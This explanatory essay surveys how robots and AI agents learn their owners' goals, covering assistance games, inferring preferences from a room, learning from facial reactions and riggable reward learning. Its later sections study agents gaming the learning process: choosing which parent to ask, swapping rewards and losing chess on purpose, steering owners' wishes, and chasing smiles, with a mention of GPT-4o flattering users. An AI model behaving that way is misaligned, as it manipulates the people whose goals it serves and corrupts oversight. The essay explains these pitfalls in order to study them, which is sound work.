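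Caution has a drawback here too, because fresh snow would be as unfamiliar to Alice's robot as lava, and the robot might avoid both. More varied evidence helps. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the program combines them, treating each as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers found this easier than writing one function to cover everything, and the robots performed better. Environments that the designer left out would still be unfamiliar to the robot.

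### Learning the goal from a person or a room

A robot can also learn what its owner wants from what the owner does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies assistance games, an idea it credits to Fern and colleagues. In these games, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts with a range of possible goals and narrows them down as it watches and helps.

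Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the table laid for dinner or cleared for work. It believes that someone who wants dinner carries plates to the table 80 percent of the time, and that someone who wants to work does so 10 percent of the time. When the owner carries plates over, the chance of dinner rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent, and the robot fetches the cutlery. It does this without receiving a reward or a rating from the owner. Asking the owner a question or being corrected also helps the robot, because it is trying to satisfy a goal that the owner knows better than it does.

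The weakness is the robot's model of people. Suppose this owner also stacks plates on the table while clearing a cupboard, and so carries plates there 60 percent of the time even when planning to work. The correct chance of dinner is then only 57 percent. The robot will be as confident as before but wrong much more often. More observations may not help, because the robot misreads each one in the same way.

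A real owner could also want any of a vast number of things. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to consider one by one. The system builds on the methods game-playing programs use to search through possible moves, and on earlier work on modelling human behaviour.

A robot can find evidence of its owner's preferences even in an empty house. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot could infer people's preferences from the state of a room, since the people who live there have already arranged it to suit themselves. Suppose a vase stands intact in a narrow hallway after the owner has walked past it for 30 days. If a careless owner had a 10 percent chance of breaking it each day, it would have survived with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. With a careful owner, who had a 1 percent chance, that probability would be about 74 percent.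 A robot that initially considered both kinds of owner equally likely should now be about 95 percent sure that the owner is careful, and should steer around the vase without being told to.

The same reasoning can badly mislead the robot about a pile of dirty dishes. If the robot assumes that people clear up whatever bothers them, it will conclude that the owner likes the pile, when the owner may have been ill or working late. To interpret the room correctly, the robot has to know what its owner would have done with more time and energy, and it can't learn that from the room alone.

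### Decoding a frown

When the owner comes home and frowns at the kitchen, the robot sees a reaction that isn't labelled as good or bad. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) is about whether an agent could learn from such reactions alone. In each round, the agent sees a situation, acts, and receives an unlabelled signal, which might be an image of a face. It has to work out what the signal means while also learning how to behave.

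The agent has to use the link between the reactions and its own choices, because sorting the reactions into groups is not enough. The images might divide into smiles and frowns, but they might divide just as neatly into daylight and lamplight, or by family member. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* shows that a program that only groups reactions must fail on some problems if it succeeds on others, because the same set of reactions can fit several different tasks.

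That link is informative only under certain assumptions. One is that the owner's reaction depends on whether the agent succeeded, and not separately on what it did. An owner who winces at the noise of the vacuum cleaner, even when pleased with the floor, violates this assumption. Another is that the reactions to success and failure differ enough for the program to tell them apart.

The agent also needs a way to tell which reaction means success, since a robot that mistook disapproval for approval could learn to annoy people. It can work this out if it knows that some policy usually fails. Suppose a robot brings one of four mugs and only one is right each time. If it picks at random, it fails 75 percent of the time, so the more common reaction must be the one that means failure.

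*Interaction-Grounded Learning* proves that the problem can be solved under assumptions of this kind and confirms the result in proof-of-concept experiments. Facial expressions at home are less reliable as feedback, since people also frown at the news and smile out of politeness. Even a robot that reads faces correctly has an incentive to produce smiles. OpenAI found roughly this fault in GPT-4o.

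### An agent that can choose whom to ask

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so it brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1.

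| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, equally likely to be either career | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 10 | 1 |

In the bottom row, a child who knows what each parent will say can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's actions change which goal it should expect to learn. When the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the right career is then a fact about the world that asking reveals but does not change.

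The middle row is less safe than it looks. Neither parent is more likely than the other to favour a particular career, but they may disagree, so the choice of parent can still decide the child's career, even though the child can't predict which way. Armstrong and colleagues show why this matters with a chess example. A coin toss decides which colour an agent will play, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50 percent chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable by their definition. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then deliberately loses.

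A riggable process can also make an agent waste effort. Suppose the father is at home and the child must lose 2 points to reach the mother. Asking her yields 10 − 2 = 8 points and asking him yields 1, so the child makes the trip. The trip is worthwhile only as a way of getting the easier goal, since a child already set on either banking or medicine would lose 2 points by travelling.

A cooking robot that learns from a family where one parent wants vegetables and the children want toast could likewise save its questions for the children. The monitored framework rules this out by assuming that the monitor either shows the true reward or hides it. That assumption removes any benefit from avoiding the owner, but it doesn't address a robot that persuades the owner to want something else. In an assistance game, the goal is fixed before play starts, so the assistant's actions can reveal it but cannot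 change it. Real owners' goals can change, though, and someone who has eaten salty food for a year may come to want it.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent uses the goal it would have learned under some fixed default behaviour, whatever it actually does. For the cooking robot, this could be the answer the family would have given if it had asked everyone at dinner on the first evening. The robot would then gain nothing by asking whoever is easiest to please. But if it didn't ask that evening, it has to estimate what they would have said, which requires an accurate model of the family.
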